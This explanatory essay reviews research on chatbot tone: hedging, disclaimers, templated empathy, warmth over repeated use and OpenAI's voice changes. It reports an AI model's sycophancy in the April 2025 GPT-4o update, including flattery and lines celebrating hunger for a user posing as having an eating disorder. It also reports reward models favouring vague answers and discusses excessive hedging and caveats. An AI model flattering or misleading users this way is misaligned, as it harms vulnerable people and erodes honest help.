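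People rated their satisfaction with refusals at about 1.2 out of 5 on average. Giving a short reason, such as "I found conflicting information", raised this to 1.91 when refusals were rare. When refusals were twice as frequent, the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. Refusing some questions also didn't make people judge the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

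Participants had nothing at stake in these questions, which may have made a wrong answer seem better than none. A flat refusal is also more frustrating than a hedged answer, and it differs from declining to take a side in a dispute. The study is therefore evidence that users dislike going without an answer, but it is weak evidence of how they react to hedges such as "probably".

A moderate amount of hedging may even please people. In a 156-person experiment based on the word-guessing game Codenames, an AI adviser that expressed medium uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than one that expressed high or low uncertainty, whether or not the advice was accurate.

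Research on human experts also suggests that people can welcome admissions of doubt. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which students read news articles about cancer research and rated the scientists who admitted the limits of their own work as more trustworthy and no less expert. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, some people who watched videos of a doctor took words like "likely" as a sign of honesty, while a few took expressions of uncertainty as a lack of confidence. The scientists gave a specific limitation, such as a small sample, but the stock phrases that chatbot users complain about seldom include one.

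Politeness causes milder problems. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared styles of chatbot feedback and found that some people had no feelings about the polite messages, while some who received direct ones were upset by how "blunt" and "curt" they were. Politeness may also make people more alert, perhaps because they hear it as doubt. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review, reports that people using a polite chatbot were somewhat better at detecting its false answers than people using a neutral one.

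### A confident voice can please more and mislead more

The first-person hedge in Kim and colleagues' experiment improved people's accuracy the most, but it was the only version that made them less willing to use the system. One participant found the AI "very non-committal" and so felt unable to trust it. A company that judged the three versions by how many people wanted to use the system again would have rejected the one that improved accuracy the most.

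A chatbot's confidence can also make its users more confident. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer. When the model also stated how confident it was, their accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9%, but their average confidence in their own answers rose more, from 68.5% to 84.5%, leaving them more overconfident than before.

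This conflict could affect training. If raters react like Nahar and colleagues' participants, a model trained on their choices will learn to guess instead of admitting ignorance. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that some reward models favour vague answers. Together, these effects could produce an assistant that sounds cautious but seldom says "I don't know", which would explain how the same chatbot can seem both evasive and overconfident. No experiment has tested this combination.

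OpenAI's rule that a chatbot should express uncertainty when it affects what the user does is a sensible compromise. It would remove the hedge from an answer about boiling an egg but keep one in an answer about the dose of a medicine. The rule is difficult to apply because it depends on an accurate estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong.

### The case for medical and legal disclaimers

Medical disclaimers have become rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% by 2025. The study counted only statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, according to EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*. Telling the user to see a doctor did not count, so this more familiar advice may not have declined as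 much.

The argument for keeping disclaimers is that many people ask chatbots questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm. OpenAI says more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* (2026) reports that nearly half of the answers in a test of popular chatbots were flawed or incomplete, and that 19.6% were "highly problematic". The test included subjects prone to misinformation, so chatbots may do better on ordinary questions. But patients often can't recognise a bad answer, and some mistakes are irreversible.

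A disclaimer also takes little time to read. At 240 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes two and a half seconds, so 14,400 readings take ten hours in total. If the disclaimer saves one person ten hours of avoidable illness, it makes up for all that reading time. It could therefore be worth including even if most readers are right to find it useless.

This calculation depends on people still noticing the sentence and acting on it, which is doubtful for general warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the evidence and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it considered. In one experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising.

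General warnings sometimes work. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did more than two other measures to help people decide when to rely on a model's answers to law-school admission questions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warnings reduced an AI's persuasive effect by 48.1% across two experiments with 3,208 people, and that general warnings worked as well as specific ones. Resisting persuasion may be easier than spotting an error, because a reader can be wary of a whole argument without knowing which fact in it is false.

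Disclaimers are therefore easier to justify when they fit the question. The 2025 analysis of medical disclaimers recommends making them compulsory, but also adapting them to the severity of the case. "Get medical help at once if the headache comes with a fever and a stiff neck" is relevant and gives the reader something to do, unlike "I am not a doctor." Readers who have learned to skip the generic disclaimer may also skip a useful warning beside it.

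Tailoring disclaimers to the user is harder. Sadi and colleagues found that models gave no fewer safety caveats to users who introduced themselves as physicians. The caveats would annoy a real physician, but a chatbot can't check the claim, and a worried patient could make the same claim.

Legal answers need similar care because the law varies by place, and a user may not know which facts or deadlines matter. A useful disclaimer would name the missing fact, such as the country or the date on a letter. Companies may also use disclaimers to limit their liability, but Blanchard and colleagues doubt they give much protection. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

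## Why can warmth that rates well in tests grate in daily use?

Raters score a chatbot's sympathy above a person's, yet some users call it hollow. One likely reason is that chatbots comfort everyone in much the same way, which a daily user has more chances to notice than a rater does. Another is that users doubt the sympathy is real, since people find the same words less empathic when they think a machine wrote them. Studies of language models directly support both explanations. The warmth may also remind people of scripted call-centre friendliness, but the evidence for this is only by analogy.

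### High scores for machine sympathy

Researchers usually test written sympathy by showing people a short account of an experience with one or more replies. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared GPT-4's replies with replies by humans, some of them trained volunteers on a Canadian crisis line. They rated GPT-4's as more compassionate, even when they knew from labels which replies came from a machine.

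This is a common result. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, cite a review of 19 such comparisons, all of which favoured the machine. The average difference was 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of *d* standard deviations means that a random machine reply beats a random human one with probability

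$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For 0.54, the probability is 65%, so the human reply still wins about one comparison in three.

People who rate AI empathy highly don't necessarily want it. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether to receive a reply from a human or an AI, and the reply really came from the source they chose. Across four studies, they chose the human 57 to 62% of the time but rated the AI's replies as more empathic.

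The AI's lead depended on the human replies it was compared with. On a seven-point scale, it was more than 0.8 points when undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies to imaginary troubles, but about 0.2 points against human replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality. In the last study, 148 people described their own experiences, and the lead was 0.26 points.

The choice of questions may also explain some of the contradiction. Wenger and colleagues asked mostly for positive judgements, and they acknowledge that people might also have called the AI's replies "disturbing" if asked. Perceived authenticity, or how sincere a speaker seems, comes closer to what users mean by "hollow", and the AI did not reliably score higher on it than good human replies. A user can therefore agree that a reply is empathic and still find it hollow.

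### A template for sympathy

Gueorguieva and colleagues looked at what the replies contain. They defined ten "tactics" that people use to express empathy in writing. The table illustrates them with invented replies to someone whose cake collapsed before a party.

| Tactic | Example | Part of the machine template? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear that." | Yes |
| Paraphrasing | "You spent all afternoon on that cake." | Yes |
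| Validation | "Anyone would be upset." | Yes |
| Empowerment | "You'll get it right next time." | Yes |
| Advice | "Keep the oven door shut for the first half hour." | Yes |
| Information | "Cold air can make a cake sink." | Yes |
| Reappraisal | "Your friends are coming to see you, not the cake." | Yes |
| Self-disclosure | "Mine collapsed at my sister's wedding." | No |
| Questioning | "What size of tin did you use?" | No |
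| Assistance | "Shall I bring one round?" | No |

In their first study, the researchers collected 303 replies from three language models and 290 from hired writers with a background in psychology, all to Reddit posts. Human annotators marked each tactic in the order it appeared. In the second study, a language model marked the tactics in 2,962 replies from three newer models and 1,000 highly rated comments by Reddit users.

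The researchers then searched for a sequence that described as many replies as possible. The template they found works like this:

1. The reply may open with an emotional expression.
2. It paraphrases and validates, in either order and as often as it likes.
3. It may add one more emotional expression or a word of empowerment.
4. It gives advice or information, or paraphrases again.
5. It offers more validation, emotion, empowerment or reappraisal, then goes back to step 4. It can go round this loop twice.

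A shorter reply also counts if it follows the sequence through at least step 4 and then stops. The first seven examples in the table, read from top to bottom, make a reply that fits.

| Writer | Replies that fit | Share of a fitting reply that the template covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hired writers | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit users | 6% | 90% |
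| GPT-4o | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 60% | 81% |

The last four rows are a better test of the template because they cover new models, whereas the researchers had built the template from the first study's replies. It fitted the new models less well but still described most of what they wrote.

The template is loose, however. Two replies can both fit it without sharing a sentence, and the models do refer to the details of each person's trouble. Gueorguieva and colleagues compare the result to a predictable cadence, not an automated voicemail message. Users who tire of it are reacting to the rhythm as much as to particular words.

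The 6% for Reddit users also exaggerates the contrast. About 68% of them mentioned an experience of their own, which the template does not include. Even if every Reddit user began with "That happened to me too", almost none would match the template. People may have templates of their own that the researchers did not look for.

Comparing one model to a crowd raises a similar problem. The human replies came from many writers, whereas a daily user usually hears from one assistant. A fairer comparison would be with one friend, who may also comfort everybody in the same way. But a friend can draw on experiences nobody else has had, and none of the machine replies in the first study disclosed any personal experiences.

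The template may rate well and sound the same each time for one reason. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares AI empathy to the "wisdom of the crowd", the tendency of a group's average guess to beat most individual guesses. A model learns from billions of words by people consoling each other and predicts what supportive language usually looks like. This removes clumsy remarks, which raises the ratings, but it also removes personal details such as the sister's wedding.

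### How many replies does it take to notice?

A reader can learn little from one reply about whether its writer follows a template. In the first study, the template fitted about 85% of machine replies and 40% of human ones, so a reply that fits multiplies the odds that the writer has the machine's habits by about 2.1. A reader who had thought this 50% likely would now think it 68% likely.

Suppose the reader sees ten replies and nine of them fit. If the replies are independent, the odds become

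$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.40}\right)^{9}\times\frac{0.15}{0.60}\approx 220$$

to one. The evidence goes from slight to overwhelming within ten replies. Real readers would need longer, because they aren't looking for a pattern and don't know these percentages. Gueorguieva and colleagues also suggest that the pattern becomes noticeable only after several interactions, but they did not test this.

The rating experiments are a problem for this explanation because many raters saw several replies. In the first three studies by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, each person read ten replies from GPT-4. Participants in the first two studies by Wenger and colleagues chose the AI in about eight of their 20 trials. Both groups still rated the AI's sympathy higher on average. Either the irritation takes more than ten replies to develop, or it matters more when the trouble is the reader's own.

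*MATE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) had 29 young Koreans discuss 33 increasingly personal questions with GPT-4o, in three stages of about 15 minutes. The model had a personality and also talked about itself. In interviews afterwards, one participant complained of "generic, surface-level empathy statements" built from keywords. Another found the conversation so "formal and formulaic" that it felt like getting responses from a machine.

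After many replies, these participants had noticed things they might have accepted in a single reply. But they also reported feeling closer to the chatbot after each stage. Talking about oneself may create closeness even when the replies are poor, so someone who calls a chatbot hollow may still be growing attached to it.

Hong and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with 53 new participants. The model now criticised and rewrote each reply before sending it, to make the tone more natural and the empathy more selective. Complaints about stiffness became less prominent, but the model also agreed with people more. One participant called it "almost too inhumanly positive". Among those whose chatbot had a personality like their own, 10 of 16 complained of excessive positivity, compared with 1 of 13 in the first study.

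The rewriting instructions may have caused this, because they told the model to offer empathy when the user's concern matched its personality. After the first stage, people felt closer to the rewritten chatbot than the earlier participants had felt to the original, so a 15-minute test would have shown an improvement. By the third stage, the difference was no longer reliable.

A standard automatic measure of empathy also did not distinguish the 20 participants who found the chatbot's empathy hollow or excessive from nine who found it well judged. The measure scores each reply on its own, so it can't detect when the chatbot keeps repeating the same reassurance.

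### Warmth over a month

Repetition can increase liking. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc found that people liked nonsense words and unfamiliar characters more after seeing them more often. With messages, this effect seems to have a limit. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty reported in 1979 that students who heard the same argument three times agreed with it more than those who heard it once, but agreement was lower again among those who heard it five times. An assistant's warmth could therefore become more pleasant before it becomes tiresome.

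The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best evidence on how the appeal of a warm chatbot changes with repeated use. Participants talked to either a warm or a cold chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated it each time on scales from 0 to 100. They rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

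Only about half of that change came from people tiring of warmth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points. The average user still preferred warmth at the end, so "grate" is too strong a word for most people's reaction. The trial shows that warmth appeals to people more at first than after repeated use, so developers who train on choices from single conversations will tend to make their chatbots too warm.

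Emotional conversations lost their appeal in a similar way. People who discussed personal matters initially liked their chatbot 3.9 points more than people who discussed politics. This advantage shrank by 0.2 points per session and had almost disappeared after 20 sessions. Participants in every group also felt less understood by the chatbot over the weeks, and the decline was faster with warmer versions.

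Individuals again differed from the average. Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness when conversations ended rose or fell. About 41% liked it less over time, but more than half of those became more attached to it. Some would have fallen into these groups through ordinary fluctuation, but the result suggests that a user can tire of a chatbot's manner without wanting to give it up.

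The trial does not show that a repeated template caused the decline, because the researchers did not measure repetition. People could have tired of the warmth even if the chatbot had expressed it differently each time. One result suggests that more personal content would not have helped much. Participants whose version remembered earlier conversations clearly noticed its memory, but it made no reliable difference to how engaging or likeable they found the chatbot.

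The warm versions' helpfulness ratings, by contrast, stayed about the same over the month, so participants were not just getting bored with the study and rating everything lower.

### Stock phrases

A repeated phrase can start to grate sooner than a general manner because people recognise it more easily. One participant in the study by Hong and colleagues noticed that nearly every reply ended with "Shall we move on to the next question?" The experiment's list of questions prompted this line, but a closing offer of more help has the same effect in an ordinary chat. If an assistant uses a phrase in one of every five replies, someone who reads ten replies a day will see it about 730 times a year.

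Users also see these phrases outside the chat. As more people write with a model, the expressions it uses most turn up in emails, reviews and social media posts, and Pew has found such language spreading on the web. A reader can therefore be tired of a phrase before an assistant uses it, while someone new to it may find nothing wrong with it.

This makes complaints about phrases hard to interpret. A user may object to a phrase because it is empty, because they have seen it too often, or because it now marks a text as machine-written. Replacing the phrase would help for a time in all three cases, but the complaint would probably return if the assistant used the replacement just as often.

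Gueorguieva and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that people will get used to the template and come to expect it from each other. The assistant would then sound less odd only because people had begun to write like it.

### The same words from a machine

People can disbelieve a chatbot's warmth even the first time they encounter it. To test this disbelief, researchers show people the same text but vary what they say about its author. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine such studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, people described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and received a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but half of the participants believed a person had.

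In Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025), participants found AI-written replies more empathic when they believed a person had written them. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study for a class at Stanford with a newer model and found a slightly larger effect. Both groups in the replication rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average, so people who knew a machine had written them were not repelled.

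The table compares these effects with those for two kinds of advice. The last column shows each effect converted with the earlier formula. A value of 50% would mean the label made no difference.

| Study | Text | Advantage of the human label for empathy, in standard deviations | Chance that a reader who sees the human label gives the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | Reply to the participant's own experience | 0.34 | 60% |
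| Zhao | Reply to the participant's own experience | 0.47 | 63% |
| Reis and colleagues | Medical advice | 0.27 | 58% |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Relationship advice | No reliable difference | |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Relationship advice (sharing the reader's emotions) | 0.21 | 56% |

The medical result comes from *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024). It may have little to do with feelings, because the AI label lowered ratings of reliability and empathy by about the same amount. Advice that supposedly came from a human with an AI's help was rated no better than advice from an AI alone, even though the human could have cared about the patient. General distrust of AI would explain both findings.

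The studies of emotional support are better evidence that people doubt the feeling itself. Rubin and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing emotions and caring. In Zhao's replication, the label had no reliable effect on how much understanding participants saw in the reply. We would expect this if readers accept that a machine can understand but not that it can feel. The label should therefore weaken "You spent all afternoon on that cake" less than "I'm so sorry to hear that."

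*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found weaker effects with relationship advice. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the human or AI label made no reliable difference to any rating. The researchers thought participants might not have paid enough attention to the label, since 288 others had not remembered their instructions. In a second experiment, with 500 people, they repeated the label on every page beside a picture of a person or a robot. The AI label then lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.26 standard deviations and of shared emotion by 0.21.

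In the same experiment, the writing affected ratings more than the label did. People rated the AI's advice 0.53 standard deviations above human advice, regardless of the label. But Festor and colleagues had used the 50 AI texts that earlier readers found most human, from a model instructed to sound human. The result may not hold for replies in a typical assistant voice, which could remind readers with every sentence that a machine wrote them.

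Everyone who uses ChatGPT knows that it is a machine, so tests that hide the author overstate how well people will receive its sympathy in daily use. But labelling a reply as machine-written lowers its rating by only about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, which is usually less than the machine's average lead of 0.54. This fits the experiments in which people knew the source and still rated the machine higher. *AI-Generated Empathy*, the review that reports the average, also describes how people rate the machine's language higher but mark a reply down when they believe a machine wrote it.

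Disbelief also can't easily explain why irritation would grow, because a new user already knows that the assistant is a machine. But repetition could add to disbelief if a user forgets about the machine while its replies seem to fit, then remembers when it repeats the same reassurance. One of the Korean participants made this connection, complaining that the chatbot "only validated" their responses and felt like an AI that agrees with everything. No experiment has tested whether repetition increases the effect of the label.

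### Friendliness from a script

People complained of hollow warmth long before chatbots. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild studied flight attendants for *The Managed Heart* (1983) and called part of their work "emotional labour", meaning that they were paid to manage their feelings in order to produce a display for customers. Their trainers told them to treat the cabin as their own living room. Hochschild argued that as companies sell more managed feeling, people value unmanaged feeling more.

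Emotional labour only partly describes the assistant voice, because it requires a worker with feelings to manage. Hochschild tells of a passenger who asked a flight attendant why she wasn't smiling. The attendant got him to smile first, then told him to hold it for fifteen hours. A smile from someone who can get tired shows at least some effort, but an assistant can be equally warm to millions of users without tiring.

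In *Language and Power* (1989), the linguist Norman Fairclough used the term "synthetic personalisation" for addressing a mass audience as if each person were being treated as an individual. One of his examples is "Have a nice day". The term also fits an assistant that tells everyone their question is great, and it applies regardless of what the speaker feels.

In *Good to Talk?* (2000), the linguist Deborah Cameron described British call centres where managers gave workers scripts, told them to smile so that callers would hear it, and monitored their calls. Developers shape a chat assistant's voice in a similar way, by writing down how it should sound and rewarding replies that comply. Human-like tone in chatbot replies is also linked to low status, as we would expect if the assistant sounds like a service worker.

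For *Is "service with a smile" enough?* (2005), Alicia Grandey and colleagues showed people videos of a hotel check-in in which the clerk's smile seemed either sincere or false. Viewers found the sincere clerk friendlier, but sincerity increased their satisfaction only when the clerk also did the job well. If the same is true of chatbots, a more convincing tone would do little to satisfy someone who has just received a wrong answer.

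None of these researchers studied chat assistants, and the analogy could mislead. A caller who dislikes a script may sympathise with the worker who has to read it, or resent the company for imposing it. The caller may also hope to get past the script to a person who will bend the rules, but a chatbot's user has no such person to reach. The hollowness could feel worse for that reason, or it could matter less because nobody is suppressing a real reaction.

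If the assistant voice grates mainly because it resembles service talk, it should bother people least in customer service, where they expect it. The technology employees described earlier wanted considerably more empathy from a customer-service chatbot than from one that helped with code, which gives this some support. But people contact customer service when something has gone wrong, and that may be why they want sympathy, whether or not it sounds scripted.

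## What happened when companies changed the voice?

Users have complained when a company made its assistant more flattering, and also when it made it cooler. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. In August it brought GPT-4o back because some users found its replacement cold. Since then it has repeatedly adjusted ChatGPT's tone and given users settings to change it themselves. Changes like these are natural experiments that let people compare the assistant before and after. The comparisons are imperfect because the assistant's abilities usually changed along with its voice, and most of the evidence comes from people who chose to complain.

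### A new script for Clippy

Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated paper clip known as Clippy, offered help to users of the company's office software. Many people hated it. In 1998, Microsoft asked Clifford Nass, who had worked on the experiments with flattering computers described earlier, for evidence that it could be improved.

In *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, Nass blames users' dislike of Clippy on its manners, which would make a person unpopular too. Clippy offered to help with the letter whenever a user typed "Dear", no matter how often that user had refused. It also repeated unhelpful answers and never learned anyone's name.

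Nass rewrote Clippy's script without changing the help it gave. Clippy now asked whether its answer had been useful. If the user clicked "no", it replied, "That gets me really angry!" and opened an email of complaint to Microsoft's support manager. A couple of minutes later, it urged the user to be tougher. Nass showed this version to 25 people and reports that virtually all of them loved it, including one who had hated Clippy.

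The new Clippy expressed a feeling it did not have, and people liked it for taking their side. That is close to the sycophancy that chatbot users complain about. But Nass describes only first impressions and no comparison group. The old Clippy's worst flaw was repetition, and the new one would also have said the same thing after every failure. Microsoft never adopted the script, so nobody found out whether people would still like it after repeated use.

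### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. It had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. In its release notes, OpenAI described "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model more proactive, but did not mention praise.

Users noticed GPT-4o's praise. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's own forum, complained that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". Some replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger.

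OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

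The earlier example of preference training can show how this might happen. Suppose that the main signal takes 0.1 points off a reply for opening with praise, while users' ratings add 0.4. If the ratings have a share *w* of the total weight, the reward for praise is

$$0.4w-0.1(1-w)=0.5w-0.1$$

With the same starting point as before (10% of replies open with praise, and β is 0.1), the main signal alone would reduce praise to 4% of replies. Giving users' ratings a 15% share would raise that to 8%, still below the starting point. If a second change favoured praise equally and also had a 15% share, praise would reach 15% of replies. Two changes that each look harmless can therefore together make the model more flattering. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real weights.

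The update had also passed OpenAI's checks before release:

- **Automatic tests** of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to approve a release tracked sycophancy.
- **A/B tests**, which give some users the new version and compare their ratings, choices and usage with everyone else's, suggested that people liked it.
- **Expert testers**, who chat with each new model to get a feel for it, had doubts. Some worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy.

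OpenAI released the update because the A/B tests were favourable, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thinks its biggest mistake was using the tests to overrule people's judgment.

The A/B test results may still have been accurate. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If 55% had preferred the new version and 45% the old one, the test would have favoured the update even though 225 million people preferred the old version. The test may also have ended before the praise became tiresome. OpenAI's explanation suggests this, since the company blamed itself for neglecting how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

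The episode is better evidence about the voice than most because OpenAI had not announced a more flattering model, so the first people to object noticed the flattery unprompted. Later ones had probably seen the jokes about it. But the update also made the model validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. Some people objected to what ChatGPT agreed with, and their objections would have been fair even if it had approved of the same things in a dry voice.

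OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and to announce subtle changes. It has not published ratings from before and after the rollback, which would have shown whether the average user was happier without the flattery.

### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and several other models from its apps for most users. According to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and a large proportion of users praised it as more professional and capable. Others were furious. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) identified the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest complaint on Reddit's ChatGPT forum the day after the launch.

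OpenAI gave in quickly. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that by 11 August, paying users could choose GPT-4o again and Altman had promised a warmer tone for GPT-5.

These users wanted back the GPT-4o that remained after the April rollback, so they were not asking for the most flattering version. There is also no evidence that the same people complained in April and in August, and ChatGPT had enough users for both groups to be large.

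*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described its role in the writer's work. One user compared the switch to GPT-5 to "meeting a new person". Another didn't care that GPT-5 was more intelligent, because "a lot of smart people are assholes".

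The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, and people who did not object to the change were unlikely to use a hashtag demanding its reversal. The posts therefore show why some users cared about GPT-4o but not how many did.

Customers of companies other than OpenAI also get attached to an assistant's voice. Five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people attended a "funeral" in San Francisco for Claude 3, whose models Anthropic had retired. The mourners lamented the loss of Claude 3's voice, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

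### Did people miss the tone or something else?

GPT-5 changed much more than the tone in August. It also switched between models automatically. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) blamed this switching for users' anger. A user annoyed by a curt reply might have been reacting to GPT-5's style or to the system's choice of a weaker model.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, of about 4,900 Reddit posts from the GPT-5 period, 12.2% expressed frustration with a version of the product, 11.3% objected to the removal of GPT-4o and the loss of control, and 7.6% were about missing conversations. In total, 1,332 posts made at least one of these complaints. About 30% of these also involved therapy, companionship or some other emotional use of ChatGPT. The rest did not present the loss as an emotional one, though some may have come from people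 who disliked the new tone.

People also objected to how OpenAI had treated them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyzed roughly 57,000 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 15.3% were about OpenAI's response and whether to trust the company, and 14.9% described experiences with the model. Lai found that 16 of the 31 posts with words such as "forced" demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of the others. These users might have accepted GPT-5's tone if they had been given a choice.

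Users called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, notes that no published study had measured whether this was true. It concludes that the models' empathy had not changed. A reply can be as empathetic as before and still sound colder if the jokes, emoji or familiar phrases are gone.

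*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), the largest study of these reactions, covers several companies and draws on 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. A language model classified each post about a single model as positive, neutral or negative, and the study then compared equal periods before and after each release.

| Release | Change in positive posts (percentage points) | Change in negative posts (percentage points) |
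|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +3.7 | +0.1 |

GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release, but a burst of new complaints could explain the whole shift in sentiment, even if everyone who had been content stayed content and kept posting. Across the whole study, 38% of posts were negative and 20% positive. Adding 199 negative posts to 1,000 posts with these proportions would raise the negative share by 10.3 points and lower the positive share by 3.3, which is almost exactly what happened after GPT-5. The shift therefore does not mean that a tenth of users turned against the model.

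Reddit users became much more favourable towards Claude after Claude 4 came out in May 2025, but its tone may not be the main reason. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4 did tell the model not to open replies by praising the question. However, the subjects that became more common in users' posts were coding and automation, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to Claude Code, a programming tool that became generally available with the new model. The figures for Google's Gemini 2.5 also don't distinguish the effect of its voice from that of its abilities.

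### Changes of tone since August 2025

OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer within weeks of its launch. Fla's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 for warmer, more approachable chat responses* reports that the update added phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start", and that OpenAI's internal tests found no increase in flattery. A user who considers "Good question" flattering would dispute that result. One reader commented that they wanted "the least annoying AI", with the answer "in the least amount of words", and another preferred formality to a "super bubbly" tone.

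The table lists this and later changes that OpenAI announced.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 gets phrases such as "Good question" | Warmer |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant is warmer by default | Warmer |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational | Warmer |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes "more measured and grounded" and puts the most important information first more reliably | Cooler |
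| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant has fewer caveats and proclamations, then fewer teasers such as "If you want…" | Plainer |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant gives fewer replies that are too long or full of bullet points | Shorter |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT's spoken voice uses a wider range of phrases while it searches | More varied |

GPT-5.1 was OpenAI's main response to the people who missed GPT-4o. In *GPT‑5.1* (2025), OpenAI said users had told it that an AI should be "enjoyable to talk to" as well as smart. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that opinion on Reddit partly recovered, mainly because complaints about losing GPT-4o declined rather than because users were enthusiastic. Some of this recovery would probably have happened without any change of tone, since anger fades and paying users had GPT-4o back.

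By March 2026, OpenAI was correcting the opposite fault. It admitted that GPT-5.2 Instant could be "cringe", 9to5Mac reported, because it was overbearing and made unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings. For example, it told people, "Stop. Take a breath." That suits someone in a panic, but someone who has asked an ordinary question may find it patronising because it implies that they are upset. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes the correction as a response to user feedback and says that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks".

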